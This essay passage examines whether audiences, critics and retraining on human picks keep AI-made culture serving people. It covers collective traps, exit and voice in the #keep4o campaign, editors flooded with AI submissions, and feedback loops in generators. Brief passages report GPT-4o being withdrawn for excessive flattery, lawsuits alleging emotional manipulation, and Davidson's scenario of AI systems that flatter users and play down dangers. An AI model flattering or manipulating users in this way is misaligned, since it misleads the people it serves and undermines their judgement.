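People can also choose carefully and still end up with something they don't want. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real money at stake to measure how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. Economists usually measure a product's worth by how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off.

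But the measure doesn't count the harm that a popular platform does to people who aren't on it, such as being left out of their friends' conversations. When Bursztyn and colleagues included this harm, they found that both platforms made students worse off. According to the 2023 version of the paper, large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

For example, suppose an app that everyone uses leaves a student 10 points worse off than if it didn't exist. If she alone quits, she misses the jokes and the invitations, and is 30 points worse off instead of 10. She is right to stay, and her choice looks like a gain of 20 points. Every other student reasons the same way, so they all stay and each loses 10 points.

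College students may care more than most people about being left out, so the result may not apply as strongly to everyone. It also matters less for culture that people enjoy alone, but much of culture is valuable because others share it. Slang, fashions, standards of beauty and the series everyone is discussing could spread in this way, whether people or AI made them. In such cases people's choices decide what survives, and each person may choose wisely, but together they produce something that many of them would vote against.

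### Would people copy those who flourish?

Tom Davidson responds to much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that AI could exploit people's psychological weaknesses, as he says TikTok already does. But he expects the people it exploits to do visibly badly and lose status and influence. He expects people who choose culture that helps them flourish to do visibly well, and others, including later generations, to copy them. If so, people don't need to pick well at first, because they can learn from one another's mistakes.

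The argument is plausible for many habits. If one student stays up until four every night watching videos and fails her exams, her friends may well decide not to copy her. Davidson doesn't claim the argument settles the matter, and it works only under certain conditions.

To pick what serves them, people have to be able to see the harm and what caused it. A viewer who watches 19 videos and gets almost nothing from them looks just like one who enjoys them. Sometimes the harm is obvious but the cause isn't. Patients who died after bloodletting were already ill, so people could blame the illness, which may help explain why the practice lasted for centuries.

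The harm also has to appear before the habit has spread too far. Suppose 1% of people take up a new kind of AI companion, the number of users doubles every year, and the harm takes ten years to show. Everyone will be using it after about seven years, so when the harm appears, there will be no non-users left for people to compare themselves with or copy.

People who flourish must also gain status for it, and others must notice them. But people can gain status from popularity, wealth or skill at getting attention. People still on an app don't see someone who does well because she left it, and the people it promotes may not be flourishing.

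Copying could even make a collective trap worse. The student who quits alone does worse than her friends, so anyone who copies the most successful people will stay. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, copying did similar damage by spreading the habit of letting AI do most of the work.

Davidson describes how his defence might fail, in a scenario where AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Companies sell AI systems that flatter and manipulate people in increasingly subtle ways. Most people come to prefer systems that play down the dangers, and they ignore careful studies showing that these systems mislead them. People who see the problem use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they lose influence to those who don't. People still copy those who succeed, but the people who succeed are no longer those whose choices are good for humanity. Davidson finds the scenario more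 convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks other risks from AI are greater.

### Where picking works, and where it doesn't

People should be most likely to pick what serves them when they can quickly tell whether something is good, when most of its effects fall on them, and when they can easily try something else. Someone who bakes a cake from a recipe, for example, knows within hours whether it was dry, and if it was, she won't use the recipe again or recommend it. Dance music, jokes and instructions for fixing a tap are similar. For these, it probably doesn't matter much whether a person or a machine made them, as long as people can find the alternatives.

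People may need longer to find out what they gain from a novel or a difficult poem, and a critic's advice might help. What they read may also change their tastes. Even so, a disappointed reader loses only an evening or two and can choose differently next time.

Picking works less well for videos that are hard to stop watching, because people keep choosing them after they stop benefiting. It works worse still for health advice that takes years to do harm, political anger that mainly hurts other people, and fashions that people follow only because everyone else does. In these cases, people may need research, rules or an agreement with others to get what they would want on reflection.

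Kulveit worries most about cases of this harder kind. For example, the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs might feel generous and do each person very little harm at first. It would later harm everyone, including people who had never accepted it. Even a lifetime of picking good songs and recipes gives someone little practice in judging an idea like that.

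## Can audiences get what they want if they can only accept or reject?

A listener may know exactly what is wrong with a song, but on most streaming services she can only play it or skip it. The company learns that she skipped the song but not what would have kept her listening. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when a firm, school or political party gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and say what is wrong, which he called voice.

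### What a skip leaves out

Exit takes little effort, and a firm that loses customers loses money, so it can't ignore them for long. But a baker whose customers disappear doesn't know whether they left because of the bread, the prices or a rude assistant. A complaint would tell him, if a customer took the trouble to make one and he listened.

Rejecting an option gives little information about what a person wants. Suppose we describe songs by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they have drums. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of song. If a listener who wants one of these kinds skips ten songs of different kinds, she rules out ten kinds and still leaves about a million. If she instead states ten features of the song she wants, each one halves the number of kinds left, leaving 1,024.

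The example understates how well skipping works, because most people enjoy many kinds of song. If she hates drum machines, a service could work that out by comparing the songs she skips with the ones she finishes. It could also pool her skips with those of millions of other people. But this works only if the songs differ in the feature that matters. If every song on offer has a drum machine, the service couldn't tell from her skips that she wanted a drummer, however many songs she skipped.

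### When the most demanding people leave first

Hirschman's book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman thought competition had made the problem worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. Public money covered the railways' losses, so the lost revenue put little pressure on managers to improve.

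A private company can end up in the same position. Suppose a music service has 1,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and it saves $1,500 a month by replacing human-made songs with cheaper, duller ones. The 100 subscribers who care most about the music leave, which costs the company $1,000 a month. It is still $500 a month better off, and the 900 remaining subscribers would not have complained about the change.

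If those 100 people had nowhere else to go, they might have complained, but the company would have had less reason to listen. Hirschman thought voice has more influence when people could leave but haven't yet. He also thought exit works best when some customers leave quickly and others slowly, because the early departures warn the firm while the remaining customers keep it in business long enough to fix the problem.

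*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of this theory and found that people tweeted at large American airlines more when service got worse. In the paper's model, customers are more likely to speak up in markets with few firms. That is mildly encouraging for users of AI, since a small number of companies make the leading models.

Exit can also fail completely. Imagine ten music services that all play the same dull songs. Every month, 50,000 unhappy subscribers leave each service and spread evenly over the other nine. Each service gains as many subscribers as it loses, so none has a reason to change. Hirschman warned that competing firms with the same fault could pass unhappy customers around like this indefinitely. AI carries this risk because models from rival companies often give similar answers.

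Leaving may also be worse for people than staying. The students who wished that TikTok didn't exist kept using it because their friends used it. A musician who quits a streaming service over its AI songs gives up her listeners there, while the service loses only a small part of its catalogue.

### How users got GPT-4o back, and lost it again

The best-documented protest over an AI model was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and made the default in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed the older models from its consumer apps with no transition period, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Old conversations opened in the new model.

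Users objected at once, many of them in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day he replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X during those days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Few people wrote about moving to another company's chatbot. One user explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", referring to a character the user had come to know through the model. For someone who felt that way, a rival's chatbot could not replace GPT-4o, so the only option left was to protest.

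Lai also found that 27.7% of posts by people who mentioned losing their choice of model discussed rights, compared with 14.9% of other people's posts. Any difference in how often the two groups wrote about grief could be due to chance. People seem to have been asking for a say in the decision as well as for the model.

Users' complaints did more than their cancellations to bring back GPT-4o in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did. OpenAI couldn't have learned from a fall in subscriptions alone which of its many changes people disliked, but the protesters named the model they wanted. OpenAI restored it only for paying users, which suggests that the risk of losing them mattered too.

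The victory was limited from the start, because Altman said that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked a different one. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

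Campaigners disputed what that number meant. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and paying users had to switch to it by hand. If 5% of users had been able to choose it, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with a choice. OpenAI didn't publish the share among users who had a choice. Even 2% would be a small minority, and many people probably preferred the newer models. Still, OpenAI based its decision on a number that its own default setting had helped produce.

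In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking its promises and giving too little notice. This time they won no concessions. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that by October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and 472 had signed a separate one asking OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them, but OpenAI hadn't answered.

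Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). On 30 October, somebody started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum complaining that this shutdown came without the required notice, and two weeks later nobody had replied.

The people who cared kept protesting even when they had no realistic hope of winning. On 28 February, two weeks after the model had gone, more than 30 of them held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and brought hundreds of paper cranes. Hirschman later admitted, in an essay on his own theory, that he had underrated voice, partly because he had treated the effort of complaining only as a burden. People sometimes value taking part for its own sake, which can keep a protest going but doesn't give the company more reason to listen.

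### Who was speaking?

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied the campaign over a longer period, using 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement.

Neither Wu's sample nor Lai's would include many people who had happily moved to another chatbot, because they had no reason to keep posting under a protest hashtag. So the samples don't establish that these users couldn't leave. Wu also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify the posts, and the checks of its work are unfinished.

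The sample does show that some users can be heard far more than others. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. OpenAI heard a great deal from people who loved GPT-4o and presumably much less from people who were content with GPT-5 or never noticed the change. A company that gave in to every loud campaign would often serve a minority against everyone else's interests.

What the campaigners wanted may not have been good for all of them, either. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Seven lawsuits that November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Other users said it helped them through depression. The model could have manipulated some people and helped others. A company can learn what people want much more precisely from voice than from exit, but voice doesn't establish whether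 they would benefit from getting it.

### Turning down the AI in a feed

Other complaints have been about AI content in general, and some platforms have responded by adding settings. In October 2025, Pinterest began letting people reduce the number of AI-made pictures in their feeds. TikTok (2025) announced a month later that it would test a similar control for videos, alongside its existing controls for topics such as dance and sport. TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025) notes that users could ask for more or less AI-made content but couldn't remove it completely.

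Indicator, a newsletter about online deception, welcomed TikTok's planned control as good news about "AI slop", a common name for careless AI-made content. Complaints about slop probably prompted the control, but TikTok presented it as being for people who love AI videos as well as those who don't. Nobody outside the company can say whether TikTok was responding to what people wrote or to how quickly they scrolled past AI videos.

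A company learns more from a control like this than from a skip, because the control identifies a whole category. But the company still doesn't learn people's reasons, since a viewer who is tired of fake news clips and one who objects to AI-made art would both move the setting the same way. The control also affects only the feeds of people who find it. Spotify and the video app diVine instead filter AI content across the whole system, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*. Spotify's filtering draws on both exit and voice, because it uses listeners' skips and reports.

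### What artists and listeners won by complaining

Artists have sometimes won more than audiences have. In November 2022, the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator and told artists to opt out if they didn't want AI developers to train on their work. After an outcry, it reversed the default within about a day, although developers could still ignore the new setting. A month later, artists filled the front page of ArtStation, a site for professional portfolios, with images protesting AI art. ArtStation gave them a tag to forbid AI training on their work but continued to allow AI-made pictures.

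Voice produced both changes, since each site acted before many artists could have left. But the artists could have taken their pictures with them, and the sites needed those pictures. The risk of losing musicians may also help explain why Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or largely by AI in January 2026. A single listener has much less leverage, unless she can get many others to join her.

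Listeners have had more success with labels. Most streaming users in the Ipsos survey wanted services to tell them about AI-made music, and Apple has since decided to label it. Listeners could hardly have shown that they wanted labels by skipping AI songs, because people who can't hear the difference don't know which songs to skip. The request had to be made in words, through surveys and musicians' complaints. It is less clear how much either influenced Apple, which also has to please record companies.

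### Does a prompt give people a voice?

Defenders of human choice can reply that AI gives audiences far more say than they ever had. In 1970, a listener who disliked a radio programme could switch it off or write a letter that perhaps nobody read. If she dislikes an AI-generated song today, she can ask for a slower one in Portuguese, with a cello instead of the drum machine, and hear it a minute later. She doesn't need to organise a campaign or know anyone at the company.

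The reply seems right for her own song. Her sentence includes several of the features that ten skips couldn't convey, and she can keep correcting the result. The reply is weaker when people can't describe what they like. OpenAI said feedback about GPT-4o had shaped its newer models, and it offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but many campaigners still wanted the old model. They may have valued something that no setting captured, or just the old model's familiarity.

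But her request changes only what she gets. The service's other listeners still hear the drum machine and don't know that anybody objected. GPT-4o's users could tell the model almost anything they liked, but they couldn't use a prompt to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it, because that was a decision about what to offer everyone. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 46% asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, neither of which a chatbot can grant.

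A good prompt could even weaken voice, as trucks did on Nigeria's railways. Suppose 50 of a story generator's 1,000 users can't stand its sentimental endings. If they couldn't change the endings, some of them would complain, and the company might improve them for everyone. But if each can fix the problem with a line of instructions, they have no reason to complain. The other 950 keep reading sentimental endings, though some of them would have preferred something else if they had seen it.

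The company does have a record of those 50 instructions, and broadcasters never had such a record. It could count the changes people ask for and discover a common complaint that nobody had made in public. The company decides whether to look and what to do about what it finds. It might improve the endings, or it might decide that 5% of users is too few to matter, as OpenAI did with a smaller share.

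Public complaints are harder to set aside than private requests, because other people can read them and join in. By the time Wu collected them, the #keep4o posts had received about 58 million views. Companies could give private requests some of the same force by regularly publishing counts of what people ask for and don't get, with personal details removed. A rival could then see that thousands of listeners wanted a drummer, and those listeners could see that others wanted one too.

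## Can critics, editors and curators select better than the mass audience?

If audiences choose badly, or never see the good options, perhaps critics, editors and curators could do some of the choosing for them. They are reflective selectors, meaning that they compare many works and give reasons for their choices. A music service can ignore a listener who wants a real drummer, but a playlist curator who wants one can leave out a song without one and say why. Reflective selectors also put their names to their picks, so people can hold a bad one against them, and they can back something that hardly anyone likes yet.

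### What makes a good judge?

In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, but he thought some people judge it better than others. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

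Hume thought the standard of taste was the shared verdict of ideal critics, who have good sense, fine perception, practice and no prejudice, and who have compared many works. Comparison matters especially with AI, because generators produce similar works repeatedly. A reader who comes across one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may love it, but only someone who has seen many submissions, such as an editor who has received forty of these stories this month, can tell how common it is.

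In Hume's story, a key found at the bottom of the barrel proved the wine tasters right, but no such evidence can settle a dispute over a novel. Hume relied on time instead, pointing out that Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London after two thousand years. That test is too slow for judging this week's songs. Hume also conceded that good critics will differ because of their temperament, age and national customs, without either side necessarily being wrong.

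The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that critics could be free of prejudice. His book *Distinction* (1979) drew on 1960s surveys of about 1,200 French people. University teachers and artists were much more likely than manual workers to name Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite pieces, while workers often named *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people learn "good taste" from educated families and schools, then use it to set themselves above others. If he is right, a critic who sneers at AI-written romance novels may be defending the status of his class more than the quality of literature.

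Bourdieu's objection has some force. In Porter and Machery's study, readers who weren't poetry experts tended to prefer ChatGPT's imitations to the real poems, so an editor who insisted on Emily Dickinson would be overruling them. But someone can owe their taste to a privileged education and still notice something real, as the wine tasters did. If a critic gives reasons, a reader from another background can check them against the book. The objection seems to count most against giving one small group the final say.

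Many selectors with different tastes also protect unusual work. Suppose only one editor in 20 would accept a strange story. A vote among editors would reject it. But if the writer sends it to 50 magazines, and each editor decides alone, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

### How much do reviews, prizes and playlists matter?

Critics can still sell books. Reimers and Waldfogel's *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information* tracks the daily Amazon sales ranks of 10,641 titles in 2018 and estimates that a *New York Times* review raised a book's sales by 55% over the next five days, or by roughly 80% if the paper also recommended the book. Over the whole year, a review added only 2.8%. Critics' choices also differed from the audience's, since only 9.3% of the books that newspapers reviewed that year appeared on *USA Today*'s weekly list of 150 bestsellers.

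For each book reviewed, a professional review had about twice the effect of Amazon's star ratings. But nearly every book has star ratings, and newspapers review very few. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that star ratings made readers $35.83 million better off in total, compared with $3.18 million for professional reviews. These estimates measure how much each helped people find books they would enjoy enough to pay for. They leave out any benefit a review has for people who never buy the book, or for writers who later read the review.

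A literary prize can attract readers who are unlikely to enjoy the winning book. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared Goodreads reviews of 64 books that won or were finalists for major literary awards. After the announcement, the winners gained more readers than the other finalists, but their ratings also fell further. Many of the new readers probably chose the book because of the prize rather than because it suited their tastes. The judges may have chosen well by their own standard and still served these readers badly.

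In music, curators' decisions have influenced what large audiences listen to. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, compared songs' streams before and after Spotify added them to or removed them from its playlists. A place on Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers at the time, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000.

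Curators also seem to back some music more than its popularity would justify. Aguiar and Waldfogel studied how Spotify's curators ranked songs on the New Music Friday playlists in 2017. Songs from independent labels later did worse than major-label songs with the same rank, which implies that the curators had favoured the independents. Aguiar and Waldfogel also found some evidence that the curators favoured women.

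In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) compared Spotify's own playlists with those run by the major labels and found that independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. This may be because people with taste gave unknown musicians a chance, but the change also helps explain why a smaller share of Spotify's royalties reportedly went to the major labels, its most powerful suppliers. A curator employed by a company may have reasons for a pick that she doesn't tell listeners, and researchers can't separate those reasons from her taste using streaming figures.

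### A news editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment comparing human editors with an algorithm at a large German news site. The editors chose about 80 articles for the homepage and decided their order. From December 2017 to May 2018, on a randomly selected half or so of visits, an algorithm filled the fourth place with the article from those 80 that it predicted the reader was most likely to click on.

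Across all visits, the algorithm's picks got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors'. But about a fifth of the sample were people who visited only once, and the algorithm had no data on them. When the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's picks got about 4% more clicks. The editors did better with readers who had made three or fewer earlier visits. The algorithm did better from around five visits, and by 50 its advantage was 18.5%.

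The algorithm depended on fresh data. For six days in January 2018, a programming error stopped it from learning what readers had recently clicked on, and it got about 11% fewer clicks than the editors. It also did worse on days with surprising news, such as a German gold medal at the Winter Olympics. Editors could see that a story was important before there were many clicks to learn from. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and algorithm could bring up to 13% more clicks.

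The algorithm had an advantage over the editors because it could choose a different article for each reader, while they had to choose one for everybody. But it could pick only from articles that the editors had already put on the homepage, all written by people. Nobody tested how it would have chosen from everything on the internet.

Clicks are also a poor test of reflective selection. The site depended on advertising and its editors watched the click figures closely, so they were partly trying to maximize clicks, as the algorithm was. The algorithm also narrowed the range of subjects that each reader clicked on, and this effect grew as people kept visiting. An editor might put a dull but important story about pensions in fourth place, knowing that it will get fewer clicks than the algorithm's choice. To find out whether she was right, researchers would have to ask readers a week later which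 articles they were glad to have read.

### What happens when everyone submits?

An editor can compare works only if she has time to read them. In February 2023, Neil Clarke, the editor of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, reported a flood of AI-written submissions, and a few days later he stopped accepting submissions. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, recalls that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* did the same within months and that many others followed.

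Editors are still flooded with submissions. *The New Atlantis*, an American journal of science and technology, received fewer than 10 unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). If an editor spends 20 minutes on each, the monthly reading time has risen from about three hours to about 28.

If one editor at a larger magazine receives 1,000 stories a month and spends ten minutes on each, the reading takes 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. If submissions grow tenfold, the magazine needs nine more editors, or she can spend only one minute on each story.

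Skimming doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 20 of the original 1,000 stories are worth publishing, and a one-minute look keeps 90% of the good ones and 5% of the rest. She would end up with 67 stories, 18 of them good. If the 9,000 extra submissions are all poor, skimming all 10,000 would leave her with 517 stories, including the same 18 good ones. The skimming would take all her hours, and reading those 517 carefully would take another 86.

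Human curators would struggle to keep up with the volume of AI-made music. Hearing all the new AI-made tracks that Deezer receives each day would take more than 560 people listening eight hours a day, assuming three minutes a track.

Many editors now ask who wrote a work before they ask whether it is good. By July 2025, some agents and publishers interviewed for Friedman's *Agents and Publishers Confront AI Use in Submissions* already wanted writers to answer questions about AI in their first letter. *The New Atlantis* now bans even grammar fixes by AI and presumes that AI wrote anything that reads as if it did, unless the writer can prove otherwise. In August 2026, 24 Chinese literary magazines announced that they would blacklist anyone they caught submitting AI-written work and share the name with one another, as 凤凰网's *24家文学刊物联合声明* (2026) reports. The magazines complained that such work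 was taking space from grassroots writers.

A shared blacklist makes mistakes more harmful. Even at the error rate of 0.04% that Pangram's makers report for human texts, a magazine with 1,000 human submissions a month would wrongly suspect somebody every two or three months, and a shared list could bar that person from 24 magazines at once. Suspicion can do harm without a list, too. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, a novelist whose agent reportedly dropped her book denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the literary agent McKean (2026) gives her view of such checks in the subtitle, "We have so many better things to do."

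Experienced readers don't always notice AI writing. In *We Got Hosed* (3 December 2026), the editors of The Martello Journal, a small literary magazine, apologised for publishing work they now believe AI wrote. The contributor, who denies it, had recently won many awards. The editors became suspicious only after an anonymous tip.

They had chosen badly if they wanted one person's account of something to another, but not if they wanted good writing, since the work presumably still had whatever they had liked in it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, the political scientist Munger (2026) argues that academic journals should judge papers by their quality. In two months, journals had asked him to review three papers that he was sure were largely AI-written, and when he complained, the editors did nothing. His rule is fairer than a ban on AI to writers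 who use it well, but it requires editors to read a paper to find out that it is bad. They have run out of time for that, and a ban is partly a way to save time.

Editors can also stop reading submissions from strangers. Wildhouse Publishing describes editors turning to sources they already trust. Extra Teeth (2026), a Scottish magazine, still holds open calls, but each issue has only 16 places. If other magazines take fewer chances on unknown writers, Bourdieu's complaint becomes more accurate, because the writers editors already know are often similar to them.

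### Who still pays for judgement?

Critics and editors also need somebody to pay them. RealClearBooks' *The New Function of the Little Magazine* (2026) mentions critics mourning the end of *The Washington Post*'s books section and established reviewers moving to Substack, where readers pay a writer directly. The loss looks small in terms of sales, since Reimers and Waldfogel found that the *Post*'s reviews had a negligible effect on them. But newspapers also paid critics to read books that their readers hadn't asked about. A critic who lives on subscriptions can do that too, but a savage review of a famous novel may bring in more subscribers.

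Small magazines have little money. When Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* appeared in October 2026, the magazine was asking readers for $21,000 towards its 2027 issues, and 190 people had pledged $9,642. *Publishers Weekly*, which reviews books for shops and libraries, covered 6,808 books in 2000 and 5,693 in 2018. If it still reviews about that many, it covers fewer than one book for every 600 new e-books on Amazon, although it would never have considered most of those e-books.

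Large publishers have more money but may be spending less of it on human editing. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises a *Wired* feature in which anonymous bestselling authors said that big publishers were forcing AI tools into editing and that the tools had inserted made-up quotations. Anonymous complaints can't show how common this is. Some outlets now advertise human editing. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows AI for tasks such as scheduling and planning but promises that people select, edit and fact-check everything it publishes.

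### Can AI read the pile first?

An obvious remedy is to let AI read every submission and pass the best to the editor. For the magazine with 1,000 stories a month, an AI reader that forwarded 100 would cut the editor's reading from 167 hours to 17. AI might also help writers. Stan, in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, argues that it can give new novelists the editorial advice they have long struggled to get. But many writers dislike the idea of AI screening. In 2024, the science fiction publisher Angry Robot dropped a plan to sort submissions with AI almost as soon as it had announced it, because writers objected.

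Early AI models were bad at judging creative writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had creative writing experts judge 48 stories with 14 tests of creativity, and none of the language models they tried agreed with the experts better than chance. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), some of the same researchers asked leading models to pick which of two pieces of writing people had judged better, and the models still did barely better than chance. A model the researchers trained for the task was right 74% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so a good system today would probably do better.

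Even so, they show how much the editor's selection depends on the AI reader's accuracy. Suppose the quality of the 1,000 stories follows a bell curve, as the baker's recipes did. If the AI reader picks the story the editor would prefer in 74% of pairs, the story she would like best has about an 89% chance of being among the 100 she sees. If the AI reader is right in only 55% of pairs, the chance is about 22%.

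Consistent mistakes are more worrying than random ones. Suppose the 74% reader marks stories in dialect down by one standard deviation. If the editor's favourite is in dialect, its chance of reaching her falls from 89% to about 47%. She won't notice if it is missing, because the 100 stories she does see are good. She still selects, but the AI does as much of the narrowing as she does, since it cuts the pile from 1,000 to 100 and she cuts it from 100 to 10. If submissions grow to 10,000 and she still reads 100, the AI makes two of the three tenfold cuts.

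The damage is greater if every magazine uses the same AI reader. Without AI screening, the strange story that one editor in 20 would love had a 92% chance of finding a home among 50 magazines. If each magazine had its own AI reader, and each independently forwarded the story to the editor half the time, the chance would fall to 72%. If all 50 shared one AI reader that always made the same decision about the story, the chance would be 46%. Sending the story to more magazines couldn't raise that above 50%.

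An editor can guard against an AI's poor selections fairly easily by reading some of the stories it rejects. Suppose it has rejected 900 stories, 20 of which she would have wanted. If she reads 50 of the 900 at random, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20. The reading takes about eight hours. After a few months, she would know what kind of story the AI undervalues and could tell it to pass on more of them. She would then be deciding how the AI selects as well as choosing from its shortlist. This works only if she keeps doing it, and a busy publisher would cut those eight hours first.

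### Where no editor is involved

Critics, editors and curators can do some things that a mass audience can't. They can notice that forty stories are essentially the same, read an odd one that nobody else has read yet, and tell a writer what went wrong. They can also explain in public what is wrong with an idea, such as the claim that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs, and other people can judge the explanation. A listener who skips a song making that claim gives no reasons for rejecting it.

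Critics, editors and curators can't stand in for the mass audience, because a book that nobody else reads has no effect on how most people live, however much critics admire it. They also can't assess much of what AI produces, because they work on things that many people can see. When a chatbot writes a bedtime story for one child, or spends an evening persuading a lonely man to adopt a new belief, no editor or critic judges the result.

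## What happens when people's picks train the next AI system and its output shapes their taste?

A chatbot company can record which of two versions of a bedtime story a parent kept, and train its next model on such records. People's picks then affect both which works spread and what future models make, much as listeners' ratings did in DarwinTunes.

### How picks become training data

The image generator Midjourney has offered four pictures for each request and let the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users enlarged, so a developer who trains on it trains on people's picks.

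Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this goes on round after round. In each round the generator offers K options, a person picks one, and developers train the next version on the picks. Every option has a score r, and we can call e^r its appeal. The choice rule is

chance of picking an option = its appeal ÷ total appeal of the K options

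A picture with appeal 3, shown beside three pictures with appeal 1, gets picked half the time. If the next version reproduces the picks perfectly, then for each kind of picture

new share of output = old share × H

H is K times the chance that a picture of this kind wins against K − 1 random others. With four options, H is below 4, so no kind of picture can more than quadruple its share in one round. With very many options, H is the picture's appeal divided by the average appeal.

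### Why the output comes to suit the people picking

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average appeal rises in every round until there is nothing left to gain:

new average ≥ old average + (K − 1)/K × variance of appeal ÷ highest appeal

Suppose half of a generator's pictures have appeal 3 and half have appeal 1. The average appeal is 2 and the variance is 1, so when people pick from four options, the next version's average appeal is at least 2.25.

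With very many options, each picture's share grows in proportion to its appeal, so the new average appeal equals the old average plus the variance in appeal divided by the old average. That added amount is the selection term of the Price equation, with appeal as both the trait and the fitness. The transmission term is zero because the model assumes perfect retraining.

This is the best formal support for the claim that human choice keeps culture serving people. It doesn't require people to explain what they like or designers to guess it. The generator only has to produce the best things occasionally, because people's picks then train the next system to produce them more often.

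Retraining on readers' picks can even remove a generator's bias. Suppose only 10% of a chatbot's stories have sad endings, but readers shown one story with a sad ending and one without pick the sad one 60% of the time. If developers retrain the chatbot on readers' picks from random pairs, more than half of its stories will have sad endings after 12 rounds. If picks affect only which stories spread, the chatbot will keep writing sad endings 10% of the time, and readers will have to keep compensating for that bias.

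The proof also shows that the generator eventually makes only the options with the highest appeal. Average appeal can't rise above that maximum, so the gains must shrink to zero, which can happen only if the variance of appeal does too. Options that tie exactly for first place all survive, but everything else disappears, including things that people liked almost as much.

Ferbach and colleagues retrained a small image generator for ten rounds on pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. Software picked the pictures. When it was set to favour planes, the generator eventually made almost only planes. In another test, the software favoured whatever it could classify most confidently. The mix of classes became more and more uneven, even though nobody had asked for more of any class. Human pickers might have a similar effect if they favoured pictures that they could take in at a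 glance.

The people whose picks train the system may also differ from its audience. Ferbach and colleagues mention an earlier set of pictures whose raters, according to its documentation, were mostly from rich Western countries.

### How a 40% taste disappears

Suppose a generator makes songs in two styles, A and B, half of each. People hear two random songs and pick one, and A wins 60% of the pairings between the styles. If A's share of the output is p, its share after retraining on the picks alone is

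p + 0.2 × p(1 − p)

A's share goes from 50% to 55%, then to 60% and 65%. After ten rounds it is 89%, and after twenty about 99%. People still picked B in 40% of the pairings that offered both, but B is now rarely offered.

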